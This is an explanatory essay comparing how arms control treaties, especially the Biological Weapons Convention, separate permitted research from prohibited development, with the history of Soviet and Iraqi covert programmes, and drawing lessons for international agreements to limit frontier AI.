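# The line between permitted research and prohibited development in arms treaties and frontier AI

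## Research, development and deployment: the terms and the treaties

Few arms control treaties, in which states limit or give up certain weapons, forbid scientific research. They forbid later steps, such as building a weapon, testing it in the open, storing it or deploying it, so each treaty must separate the work that states may continue from the work they must stop. The same problem has come up for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Several researchers have proposed international agreements to halt or slow the development of such systems, and anyone drafting one must decide whether to limit ideas, experiments, the training of large models or their use.

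Four treaties have drawn the line in different places. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each ban a class of weapon. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which bound the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) until 2002, limited defences against long-range missiles.

### From basic research to deployment

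The standard definitions of research and development come from a handbook for statisticians. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, publishes it so that governments count their research spending in the same way. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) distinguishes three types of work:

- **Basic research** is experimental or theoretical work whose main aim is new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular application in view.
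- **Applied research** is also original investigation in search of new knowledge, but it has a specific practical aim.
- **Experimental development** is systematic work that draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to create new products or processes or improve old ones.

The types differ mainly in how people expect to use the results. In one of the OECD's examples, a physicist who models how a crystal absorbs electromagnetic radiation is doing basic research. A team that studies the absorption at different temperatures and levels of impurity, hoping for a fast and sensitive radiation detector, is doing applied research. When the team tests a new detector made with the material, it is doing experimental development.

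Now suppose the detector is for an infrared seeker, the part of an interceptor missile that finds an incoming warhead by its heat. The physicist's model of the crystal was basic research, and the search for the right impurities was applied research. Engineers then fit the crystal into a housing with a lens and electronics and try it on a bench, against a lamp that imitates a warhead. All of this work happens indoors. In *field testing*, a rocket carries the seeker over a test range towards a dummy target, and other states' satellites and radars may be able to follow the flight. *Production* begins when a factory makes 500 seekers to a fixed design. If the army keeps them in a depot, it is *stockpiling* them. *Deployment* comes when crews load the finished interceptors into launchers from which they could fire them in a war.

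The OECD warns that the order in which it lists its three types of research and development does not imply a sequence, and that the same staff may carry out all three in the same unit. It counts research and development as finished once a prototype has passed its tests and needs no more changes, but that point can be hard to find. A new fighter bomber that has reached flight tests may still need up to ten more airframes before it works properly with the rest of an air-defence system. Some of that work is still development and some is routine preparation for production, and only "engineering judgement" can separate them. Engineers also find faults during trials and have to return to the design.

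Treaty negotiators use the same words in other senses. An OECD statistician would class the bench test of the seeker as experimental development. The Americans who negotiated the ABM Treaty would have called it research, because on their reading development began only when a prototype left the laboratory ready for field testing. The meaning of "production" can vary just as much. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers it, sets rules for permitted chemical activities. Those rules define producing a chemical as forming it through a chemical reaction, so making a few milligrams in a flask counts as production.

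### Why negotiators usually leave research free

Much of the research behind a weapon is dual use, meaning it has both peaceful and hostile uses. The crystal in the seeker would work equally well in a telescope or in a satellite that looks for forest fires. The overlap is even wider in biology. NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation) points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. A ban on the underlying science would therefore also restrict the makers of vaccines and antibiotics, and few governments would sign one. The Biological Weapons Convention instead encourages its parties to exchange equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful use.

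Research is also hard to detect. A large missile-defence radar takes years to build and shows up in satellite photographs, while a study of sensor materials needs only a room and a few specialists. A ban on missile-defence research would have been very difficult to verify, and the ABM Treaty's negotiators did not attempt one. In 2001, as the United States prepared to leave the treaty, its officials still maintained that it did not prevent research or laboratory work, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*.

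States want research for their own protection, too. In an introductory note on the biological convention for the United Nations, the law professor Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021) reads the permitted purposes as covering antidotes, vaccines, protective gear and filtration systems. He adds that the convention does not ban research and development on defences against the prohibited weapons. The chemical convention likewise permits work on protection against toxic chemicals. Defensive research can also support a treaty by making cheating less rewarding. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the United States kept developing decoys and other devices to help its missiles get through, in case the Soviet Union, which had a single missile defence around Moscow, built a nationwide one.

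The opposite worry is that permitted research brings a state closer to the weapon. Arms controllers use the term *breakout* for when a state leaves or breaks a treaty and acquires the forbidden weapon before the others can respond. A state that already has a working seeker in the laboratory has only flight tests, production and installation left, so it could break out sooner than a state that must first develop the seeker, starting with its crystal.

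How much this matters depends on how long the remaining steps take and whether anyone can observe them. The ABM Treaty's drafters restricted large radars tightly so that building a nationwide defence would require several years of observable activity. In 1988 the US missile-defence organisation estimated that, even if the treaty ended at once, the Soviet Union would need until after 2000 to build a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors. With that much warning, the United States could tolerate a good deal of Soviet laboratory work.

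AI may offer far less warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement that caps the computing power used for training, and a state outside it that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap. The state would still need a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take twelve months. These figures are only a rough measure of breakout time, because they leave out how the state gets its chips and how good its methods are. A member of the agreement that already runs large data centres might not have to build anything.

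Withdrawal clauses add to the difficulty, since a state can do its permitted research and then leave lawfully. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, and the Outer Space Treaty requires one year. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build. Six months' notice was a small part of the warning a state could expect of a rival's missile defences, but for AI the notice period might be most of the warning unless states also monitor large computing sites.

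### The four treaties and how states check them

*Verification* means checking that other parties keep to an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the term broadly, for any method that gives one party more reason to believe that another is following the rules. Three methods recur in arms control.

A *declaration* is a formal report of facilities, materials or activities that a treaty obliges a state to disclose. Under the chemical convention, each state must send its first declarations to the OPCW within 30 days of the convention entering into force for that state, according to *Information About the Convention* from India's National Authority CWC. A state can make a false declaration, which is one reason for *inspection*, in which outsiders visit a site and compare what they find with what the state declared. The convention also lets one party request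 a *challenge inspection* of another, which is a short-notice visit to any site. Scher reports that no state has yet used that right.

*National technical means* are a state's own monitoring tools. Tuzmukhamedov lists seismic and space technologies, airborne radars and over-the-horizon radars among them. They work without access to the other side's territory, which made them acceptable to the United States and the Soviet Union when neither wanted foreign inspectors at its missile sites. The ABM Treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's tools or deliberately hiding things from them. These tools are good at finding radars and launchers but cannot identify the chemicals in a laboratory.

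| Treaty | Dates | Activities forbidden | Research | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Opened for signature 1972; in force 1975 | Developing, producing, stockpiling, otherwise acquiring, retaining or transferring biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them | No ban; agents allowed for disease prevention, protection and other peaceful purposes | No inspectors; states consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council |
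| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opened for signature 1993; in force 1997 | Developing, producing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using chemical weapons | Expressly among the permitted purposes | The OPCW, through declarations and inspections |
| Outer Space Treaty | Opened for signature and in force 1967 | Placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space; military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies | Express freedom of scientific investigation | No checking body; parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies |
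| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Signed and in force 1972; ended 2002 | Deploying a nationwide missile defence; developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems | No ban; limits begin at development | Each party, by national technical means; a joint commission for disputes |

Three of the four treaties forbid some kind of development, and the meaning of that word has caused a good deal of trouble. Irish (1986) remarked in *SDI and the ABM Treaty* that any lawyer would at once wonder what "develop" and "test" cover. The Outer Space Treaty largely avoids the question because its main weapons clause concerns where a weapon is, so a state can design and even build an orbital weapon on the ground without breaking that clause. The widest bans also lack the strongest checks, as the biological convention outlaws an entire class of weapon but has no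 verification regime.

### How developers make a frontier AI model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers *train* the model rather than setting the weights by hand. A program runs through large amounts of data and adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. The results depend mainly on the amount of computation (compute), the data and the methods (algorithms).

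Work on a new model usually starts with an *idea*, perhaps a way for a model to learn more from each page of text. At this point it may exist only in someone's head or on a whiteboard. The researcher then tries it in a *small experiment*, training a miniature model on a few chips. Scher cites an investigation which found that around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Few private individuals own that much, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

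Many ideas that work on a miniature model fail on a large one. Developers therefore run *scaled-up experiments*, which need many more chips and are easier to detect. They then start a *full training run*, which combines the methods that worked and can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. After that, the developer does *further training*, using selected examples, feedback and practice tasks to make the model follow instructions, solve harder problems or work with other software. The company's own staff may then use the model (*internal deployment*), often before anyone outside has access to it. *Release* comes when the company offers the model to customers or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

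AI development partly resembles the history of the seeker. Ideas and small experiments look like research, scaled-up experiments look like experimental development, and release is a kind of deployment. But no stage corresponds neatly to production. A state that has built one working seeker needs a factory, materials and time to build 499 more, and each of these gives a treaty something to limit and an inspector something to count. A finished AI model can be duplicated just by copying a file. Stockpiling also loses most of its meaning, because one hidden copy can replace any number that inspectors destroy. Running thousands of copies at once still takes a great many chips, however, so a limit on hardware can restrain large-scale use even where it cannot prevent possession.

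The stages also feed back into one another more strongly in AI than in most weapons. A model in internal deployment can write code and run experiments for its successor, whereas an interceptor in its launcher does not help to design the next one. Scher expects AI systems to carry out a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. A rule that treated internal use as separate from research, and left it unregulated, would then miss much of the research.

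These difficulties help to explain why some proposals for AI would restrict work at an earlier stage than the arms treaties did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit both chips and research, because a cap on compute alone would let progress continue through better data and algorithms. The research restrictions apply to work that would materially advance the world towards artificial superintelligence or undermine verification of the agreement, including the design of better AI chips. A dedicated office would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and work that the agreement bans outright. Research on particular applications, such as medicine, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not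 advance general abilities. That exception brings back the dual-use problem, since someone would have to judge whether a hospital laboratory's method would also improve a general-purpose model.

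## How the Biological Weapons Convention bans by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an agent based on why someone holds it rather than what it is. Arms controllers call this a *general purpose criterion*. Two laboratories may grow the same bacterium in the same equipment, one to test a vaccine and the other to fill a bomb, and only the second breaks the convention. Here too, someone has to judge what a laboratory's work is for.

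A purpose test covers newly discovered or engineered organisms without any amendment, while a list of forbidden organisms would go out of date each time one appeared. A list would also include many organisms that vaccine makers need. *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions* (Pearson, 2004) describes the purpose criterion as a key element of the convention and notes that by 2004 specialists recognised a considerably wider range of potential agents than they had 25 years earlier. A list would have been easier to apply, however. Under a purpose test, an outsider who finds a flask of bacteria cannot tell from its contents alone whether it is lawful.

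### The wording of Article I

Article I, the basic prohibition, commits each party "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain biological agents and toxins, or the weapons and equipment for using them.

Under Article I, a state may not develop, make, store or acquire the banned items, whether by purchase or gift, and it may not retain any that it already had when it joined. Tuzmukhamedov reads the article's opening words as giving up reciprocity, so a state may not make biological weapons even if its enemy has them. Article I does not mention research or the use of the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already forbidden their use in war, and later conferences of the parties affirmed that hostile use would in effect violate Article I anyway.

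The ban covers agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification for prophylactic ...". A hospital laboratory that keeps a small culture of a dangerous bacterium to check that a diagnostic test works can justify both the type and the quantity. If the hospital grew enough to fill a large tank, it could still justify the type but probably not the quantity. Article I gives no figures, so the limit depends on the work. A vaccine factory can justify far more than a diagnostic laboratory can.

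The same test applies to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Chemists can make some of them without any organism, so the article covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production".

Prophylactic purposes are those that prevent disease. A defence ministry can keep dangerous agents in its own laboratories for protective purposes. The convention does not define "other peaceful purposes".

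A second paragraph bans weapons, delivery systems and other equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins" in an armed conflict or for any other hostile purpose. It has no quantity test and no list of permitted purposes, so a state that can justify holding a small amount of a dangerous bacterium still can't have even one bomb designed to spread it.

The word "designed" makes purpose matter here too. *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), part of a study of chemical and biological warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), pointed out that unfilled weapons may differ little from ordinary equipment, such as the spraying systems on agricultural aircraft. Those spraying systems are lawful because their makers designed them for crops.

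### How research dropped out of the text

Unlike the final treaty, the first British draft would have banned some research. Britain submitted it to the disarmament committee in Geneva on 10 July 1969, according to a report by the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1969). In the August 1970 version, which SIPRI reprints, parties would have promised not to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned agents and equipment. The scholar Nicholas Sims, quoted in University of Bradford's *Lecture No 8* (2024), places this wording in the 1969 draft as well.

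The clause was awkward for the United States, which was reviewing its own biological weapons programme that autumn. On 30 October 1969 officials met at the White House under Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show them trying to separate offensive from defensive research and development. Kissinger suggested that defensive work would include warning devices and immunisation. Admiral Frank Vannoy, for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that the United States would need offensive weapons to test its defences. Kissinger asked whether this left any point in purely defensive research, and Vannoy agreed that it did not.

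Others thought they could find a boundary. Vincent McRae, of the Office of Science and Technology, said that some work, such as weapons development and better spraying, served only to strengthen the offence. Warren Nutter of the Defense Department agreed but found it "hard to draw a line". Edward Proctor of the CIA proposed that a defensive programme would not prepare for mass production. McRae suggested leaving out engineering development, the work that would let a country start production quickly.

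Ronald Spiers of the State Department said that even a defensive programme would need facilities to make agents for testing, and Vannoy mentioned a plant at Pine Bluff that was spending about $5 million a year making agents for research and development. Kissinger then asked whether offensive research for defensive purposes would be consistent with the British draft, and Spiers said it would not.

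On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States was renouncing biological warfare. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined the country's biological programmes to research and development for defensive purposes, but it still allowed research into those "offensive aspects" of biological agents that the government had to understand in order to choose its defences. The memorandum was top secret. Nixon's public statement on 25 November restricted research to "defensive measures", according to the summary in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of the official papers.

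The memorandum also associated the United States with the "principles and objectives" of the British draft, but left the draft's specific provisions, including the research clause, for officials to consider later.

The word "develop" came from the Soviet Union and its allies. They first proposed a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons, under which states would not "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire" them, and in spring 1971 they put forward a separate biological draft with the same verbs. The United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts on 5 August, and the negotiations ended on 28 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In November, Joseph Godber, a British minister, told Parliament that the final text covered much the same ground as the British draft but stemmed directly from the spring Soviet draft (Hansard, 1971).

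| | British draft, August 1970 | Soviet-bloc draft, April 1971 | Final Article I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Produce or otherwise acquire | Develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire | Develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain |
| Research | No research aimed at forbidden production | Not named | Not named |
| Agents and toxins | Types and quantities with no justification for prophylactic or other peaceful purposes | Types and quantities not designed for preventing disease or for other peaceful purposes | Types and quantities with no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes |
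| Hardware | Ancillary equipment or vectors whose purpose is to help hostile use | Auxiliary equipment or means of delivery designed to help hostile use | Weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed for hostile purposes or armed conflict |

The final text therefore combines the Soviet verbs with the British word "justification" and adds "protective", which appears in neither draft's description of permitted purposes. None of these documents records who removed the research clause or why. But removing it and adding "protective" both brought the treaty closer to the policy the United States had adopted in 1969. Britain had a similar interest, because it had decided to continue its own defensive research. SIPRI observed at the time that such research, as states then practised it, required some production, which left the meaning of the British ban unclear.

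### Where development begins

The history supports a narrow reading of "develop". The negotiators left out a proposed clause on research, so they presumably did not expect "develop" to cover it. On this reading, a state may study how an enemy might use an agent, and development starts roughly where McRae put it, when engineers begin turning knowledge into something a factory could make or an aircraft could carry.

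The grammar of Article I supports a wider reading, because "develop" applies to agents as well as to weapons. A scientist who selects or alters an organism so that it would work better in war has arguably developed an agent, even if nobody has designed a bomb for it. The OECD's definitions also treat systematic work to create or improve a product as experimental development. SIPRI took a similar view in 1971. It welcomed both the British and the Soviet drafts because they appeared to ban, or at least limit, offensive research and development, although only the British draft named research. It added that no earlier disarmament treaty seemed to have restricted such work.

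SIPRI also rejected the common objection that nobody can outlaw research. It wanted to ban the systematic search for new warfare agents, and the study and development of any found by chance, but not peaceful science that might turn up something dangerous by accident. Hardly anyone does the banned kind of work unless a government commissions it, so a ban would bind governments and leave ordinary biologists alone. This is a good argument against the claim that a ban would cripple biology, but it is weaker when a government commissions the search and calls it defence.

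In practice the two readings often lead to the same result, because most biological research needs biological material. Scientists must acquire an agent before they can experiment on it, and Article I forbids acquiring or retaining agents without a peaceful justification. The convention therefore indirectly controls much laboratory research. It does much less to restrict work that needs no agent, such as a written study of how a disease would spread through a city. On the narrow reading, such a study is lawful even if it is written to help an attack.

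At the 2001 review conference, Sims suggested that the parties could close the gap without amending the treaty. In the passage quoted in the University of Bradford lecture, he proposed that they might return to the British wording and recognise a duty under Article I not to conduct research aimed at forbidden production. That would have settled whether the article covers offensive research, but states would still have had to decide what a given project was aimed at.

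The United States found this hard even with its own programme. More than a year after Nixon's decision, the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* of February 1971 recommended a committee to define the biological research programme "more precisely" and decide which parts needed to be secret.

### The problem of proving intent

Under Article I, the test is whether an agent has a "justification", which is not quite the same as its owner's intention. Outsiders can examine a justification. If a state says it is testing a vaccine, they can ask whether the test needs this organism and this much of it. An intention is harder to examine, and it can change after a coup or an election while the contents of the laboratory stay the same.

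States discussed both approaches in the 1990s, when an Ad Hoc Group of the parties tried, in the end without success, to negotiate a protocol that would check compliance. BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000) contains the "rolling text", a working draft in which square brackets marked wording that the states had not agreed. One bracketed definition listed the purposes that the convention does not prohibit:

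- identifying, preventing and treating diseases that biological agents and toxins cause
- purposes linked with protection from biological and toxin weapons
- other peaceful purposes, "including industrial, agricultural, veterinary, research, medical and pharmaceutical purposes".

Research was now named as one of the permitted purposes. The list did not say what kind of research qualified, although the word "peaceful" still applied to it. A competing definition, also in brackets, was much shorter and covered any purpose with a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful intention". It would have made the test depend more on the state's intent.

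A proposal in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) limited protective purposes to those "directly linked" with protection from biological weapons. The February 2000 text dropped the word "directly". This small change could matter a good deal. A threat study that builds a copy of an enemy's device has some link with protection, but people could dispute whether that link is direct.

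Some delegations objected to defining these terms at all, arguing that new definitions of the words in Article I would amend the convention without following its amendment procedure. Others answered that nobody could verify compliance without definitions.

The states also disagreed about whether to limit quantities. One proposal would have set two thresholds for each listed agent, a lower one that triggered a declaration and an upper one that a defence facility could not exceed. The negotiators never filled in the figures. Supporters thought thresholds were essential for verification. Opponents, according to the BWC Ad Hoc Group, argued that nobody could say what quantity was peaceful without considering the particular work, and that a state could hide offensive activity below a limit meant for defence. Microorganisms also multiply, so a laboratory could go from under the limit to over it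 within hours. Even a small quantity could break the convention if its purpose was hostile.

The opponents of a threshold were right that it cannot replace the purpose test, but quantity can still be useful evidence. A large stock is hard to explain as defensive research, though a small one could belong to either a defensive or an offensive programme. Pearson recounts that when the United States challenged the Soviet Union in 1980 over a deadly anthrax outbreak, it asked whether an agent had been present "in quantities inconsistent with" the convention.

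Delivery equipment can be even better evidence. At the 1969 White House meeting, Spiers estimated that going from research to production would take two to three years from scratch. A colleague asked whether a country at war could save time by converting commercial plants. Vannoy thought it might, but said the delivery and packaging system would be as difficult as the agents. So a state that had kept to the second paragraph of Article I would still have a major part of the work to do, even with plenty of factories and expertise.

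Defensive research produces the most ambiguous evidence. According to SIPRI, it is likely to include looking for new agents and testing whether they would be potent in use, and at that stage it is indistinguishable from offensive research. Defenders concentrate on the most dangerous possibilities, which also alarm other states most. Secrecy makes this worse. SIPRI's preferred remedy, short of abolishing defensive preparations, was to open the work to outsiders and share as much of it as possible between countries.

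### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that raised these problems in practice. The government had run them to assess the threat from biological weapons.

- **Clear Vision** was a CIA project that built and tested a model of a small Soviet-designed bomb for spreading biological agents. Officials said that the model lacked a fuse and other parts of a working weapon.
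- **Bacchus** was a Pentagon project that assembled a small production plant from equipment on open sale, to find out how easily a terrorist group or another state could do so.
- **Jefferson** was a Pentagon plan to recreate a genetically modified strain of the anthrax bacterium that Russian scientists had described, and to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Officials said that Clear Vision and Bacchus had used only harmless substitutes for real agents. They argued that all three projects fully complied with the convention, because it allows protective work and the United States could not prepare for weapons it did not understand. Nixon's memorandum had made essentially the same allowance for agents, and the government now applied it to hardware as well.

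The defence is strongest for Jefferson. Recreating the strain would count as developing an agent on the wider reading, but Article I permits that if the type and quantity have a protective justification. A vaccine test needs only a little material, and there was a specific reason to choose this strain. This assessment would change if the laboratory made much more than the test required, or produced variants that nobody had reported elsewhere.

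Bacchus is also fairly easy to defend under the convention's text. The plant made a harmless substance, and Article I does not expressly ban production plants. The article's second paragraph covers equipment designed to *use* agents for hostile purposes, which does not obviously include equipment that grows them. But the same plant could have produced a real agent, so whether the project was lawful depended largely on what its operators put into the plant.

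Clear Vision is the hardest case, because protective purposes appear in the convention's paragraph on agents but not in its paragraph on weapons. The government's position works only if "designed" refers to the aims of the people who built the model. On that view, they designed nothing for hostile purposes because they wanted to measure a threat. If "designed" refers to the object, the position fails, because Soviet engineers designed the original bomb to spread disease and a faithful copy has the same design. The missing fuse helps the government, but if leaving out one part were always enough, a state could avoid much of the ban.

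The American record from 1969 does not settle the matter. Vannoy had argued that the United States needed weapons to test its defences, and Clear Vision followed that reasoning. But McRae had classed weapons development as offensive. Nixon's memorandum allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological *agents* but did not mention building the means to deliver them.

Critics replied that if Iran or Iraq had secretly tested a biological bomb, built a hidden production plant and planned to make a modified strain of anthrax, Washington would have rejected the same explanation and accused that country of running a weapons programme. This does not prove that the American projects were illegal, because a rival's purpose might really have been different, but it shows how much the government was asking other states to take on trust. Other governments learned of these three projects from a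 newspaper, although review conferences from 1986 onwards had agreed that the parties would exchange information about their biological defence programmes, partly to reduce this kind of suspicion.

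## How the biological ban was evaded and why it has no inspectors

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that hold its official papers, and it ran the largest known biological weapons programme in history throughout its membership. Iraq built a smaller one after signing. Both governments described their work as medicine, farming or defence, which the convention allows, and outsiders needed years to prove otherwise.

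### The Soviet programme

Soon after signing the convention in 1972, the Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons work and moved much of it outside the army's laboratories. It set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and other medicines. The Ministry of Defence funded the secret work and set its goals, while army laboratories at Sverdlovsk, Kirov and Zagorsk continued their own weapons work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he emigrated to the United States, said it had about 40 sites and more than 30,000 employees. Historians have doubted some of his other claims, but they agree that the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

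The programme covered every stage from the laboratory to the factory. An institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, altered bacteria, and Vector, an institute in Siberia, worked on viruses, including smallpox. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, engineers installed 20,000-litre fermenters to grow anthrax bacteria. The army tested agents on animals in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea.

The cover worked because much of it was true. Biopreparat made medicines, and its scientists published ordinary papers. Each secret project had an official peaceful explanation, known inside the system as a "legend", and many employees knew only their own part of the work. Some plants made civilian goods in peacetime and kept lines ready to produce weapons agents in a war. An inspector at such a plant might have found no anthrax, and would have had to argue from the building's design that it was meant for weapons.

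The first strong public evidence came from an accident. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a closed military laboratory, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax does spread that way, and the region had sick animals. The United States suspected a leak and challenged the Soviet Union in 1980, but could not get investigators into the city. When Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American scientists in 1988, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading campaigner against biological weapons, found it plausible.

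Meselson changed his mind after he was able to go there. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. His team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team's findings, published in *Science* in 1994, made the meat explanation very unlikely.

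Yet the map could not show what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson's team calculated that a few milligrams to nearly a gram of spores would have been enough to cause the deaths, although other specialists have argued that it would have taken much more. A laboratory testing vaccines against airborne anthrax might also have a gram of spores. The outbreak therefore proved that the government had lied about an accident and that the army was handling anthrax in a form people could inhale, but it did not by itself prove that the army was making a weapon.

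The proof of that came from people who had worked inside. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the organisation and its purpose. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who agreed to let their experts visit four institutes in January 1991. The visitors saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols (clouds of fine particles that people can inhale). Their hosts said it was all for defence. A staff member at Vector told David Kelly, a British microbiologist, that the institute worked with smallpox, and senior officials hurried to deny it. International rules allowed only two laboratories to hold the virus, and Vector was not one of them.

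Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and in April he banned offensive research. Russia then declared to the United Nations that the offensive programme had lasted until March 1992, though it denied having kept a stockpile. It has never let foreign experts into the three military laboratories.

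### Iraq's programme

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the terms that ended the Gulf War required it to. It therefore did most of its biological weapons work as a signatory, before it became a full party. The same terms subjected Iraq to inspectors with far greater powers than any arms treaty provides. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could go anywhere in Iraq, and the Security Council kept economic sanctions in place until Iraq had disarmed.

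Even so, the inspectors took four years to get an admission. Iraq first denied having any programme. In August 1991 it acknowledged some military research, which it described as defensive, at a site called Salman Pak. The inspectors also visited a large, heavily guarded plant at Al Hakam, where Iraqi officials said they were making protein for animal feed. The equipment was adequate for that purpose, and the plant kept operating.

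The decisive clue was that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, in 1988. UNSCOM learned this from foreign suppliers. Iraq said that its hospitals needed the medium to diagnose infections, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year. Hospitals also buy growth medium in small packs because it spoils once opened, and much of this shipment had come in large drums.

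On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk but denied putting them in weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials, who could now expect him to talk, gave UNSCOM a large collection of documents and said that Iraq had made about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax, mostly at Al Hakam. Iraq had also tested munitions and filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam in 1996.

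The inspectors never established what had happened to all of this material. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991 but lacked the records to prove it. The American and British governments treated the gaps as evidence of surviving stocks, which was part of their case for invading in 2003. After the invasion, American investigators found no such stocks. Inspectors had exposed a real programme by finding material that nobody could explain, but the two governments later wrongly inferred from the same kind of discrepancy that Iraq still had weapons.

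### Which evidence showed development

In Iraq, the quantity of anthrax indicated a weapons program, because a defensive laboratory has no use for thousands of litres of it in concentrated form. The amount released at Sverdlovsk did not reveal the laboratory's purpose, because it could have come from either a defensive or an offensive one. Growth medium was in one respect better evidence than the agent itself, since a government can quickly destroy its bacteria but cannot take back a supplier's invoices for the medium.

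Equipment was more ambiguous. A fermenter can grow anthrax or animal feed, and a defender needs an aerosol chamber to find out whether a mask or vaccine works. Equipment was stronger evidence when something about the site did not fit the official explanation, such as military guards at an animal-feed plant. Munitions tests came closest to direct evidence, because Article I's paragraph on weapons has no exception for protective purposes. But both countries tested munitions in remote places, and outsiders learned most of what they know about the tests afterwards.

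Secrecy alone was weak evidence of a weapons programme. Defence laboratories keep secrets for ordinary reasons, and the American threat-assessment projects that became public in 2001 had been secret too. Soviet and Iraqi officials told several lies about specific facts. Such lies are much stronger evidence than silence, though officials may also lie to hide an embarrassment rather than a weapon.

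Testimony made sense of the other evidence, because a person who had sat in the meetings could say what the fermenters were for. But it is the evidence a treaty can rely on least, because nobody can plan when a defector will come forward. Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after Biopreparat began. Pearson, in *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, observed that the parties had discussed Soviet and Iraqi violations at their 1991 conference and that neither case had been satisfactorily resolved since. He also saw a weakness in leaving such cases to these conferences, because an accused state takes part and can weaken the text.

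### Annual reports and visits

The parties' first remedy was to exchange annual reports, called *confidence-building measures*, which they agreed to in 1986 and extended in 1991. The reports cover a state's high-security laboratories, defence programme, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and any past offensive work. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the parties reported in any given year, and participation has only recently passed half. Nobody checks the reports, and the Soviet Union took part from the first round in 1987 without disclosing its offensive programme.

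Visits could have shown whether such reports were accurate. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed in a joint statement that each side could visit the other's non-military biological sites, and later military ones. British and American teams went to several former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994. At Pokrov, which made veterinary vaccines, they found production areas in hardened bunkers, an unusual expense for that kind of business. Russian teams then visited sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer in the United States and a vaccine maker in Britain.

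The three governments could not agree on rules for visiting the military sites. Russia wanted equal access to American and British facilities, and to some in other countries. It claimed to have found suspicious capacity at the Western plants, and the companies complained about the risk to their trade secrets. The process had lapsed by about 1996. The visits had covered sites where Russia's civilian cover had already failed, but had not reached the military sites, which never had a civilian cover.

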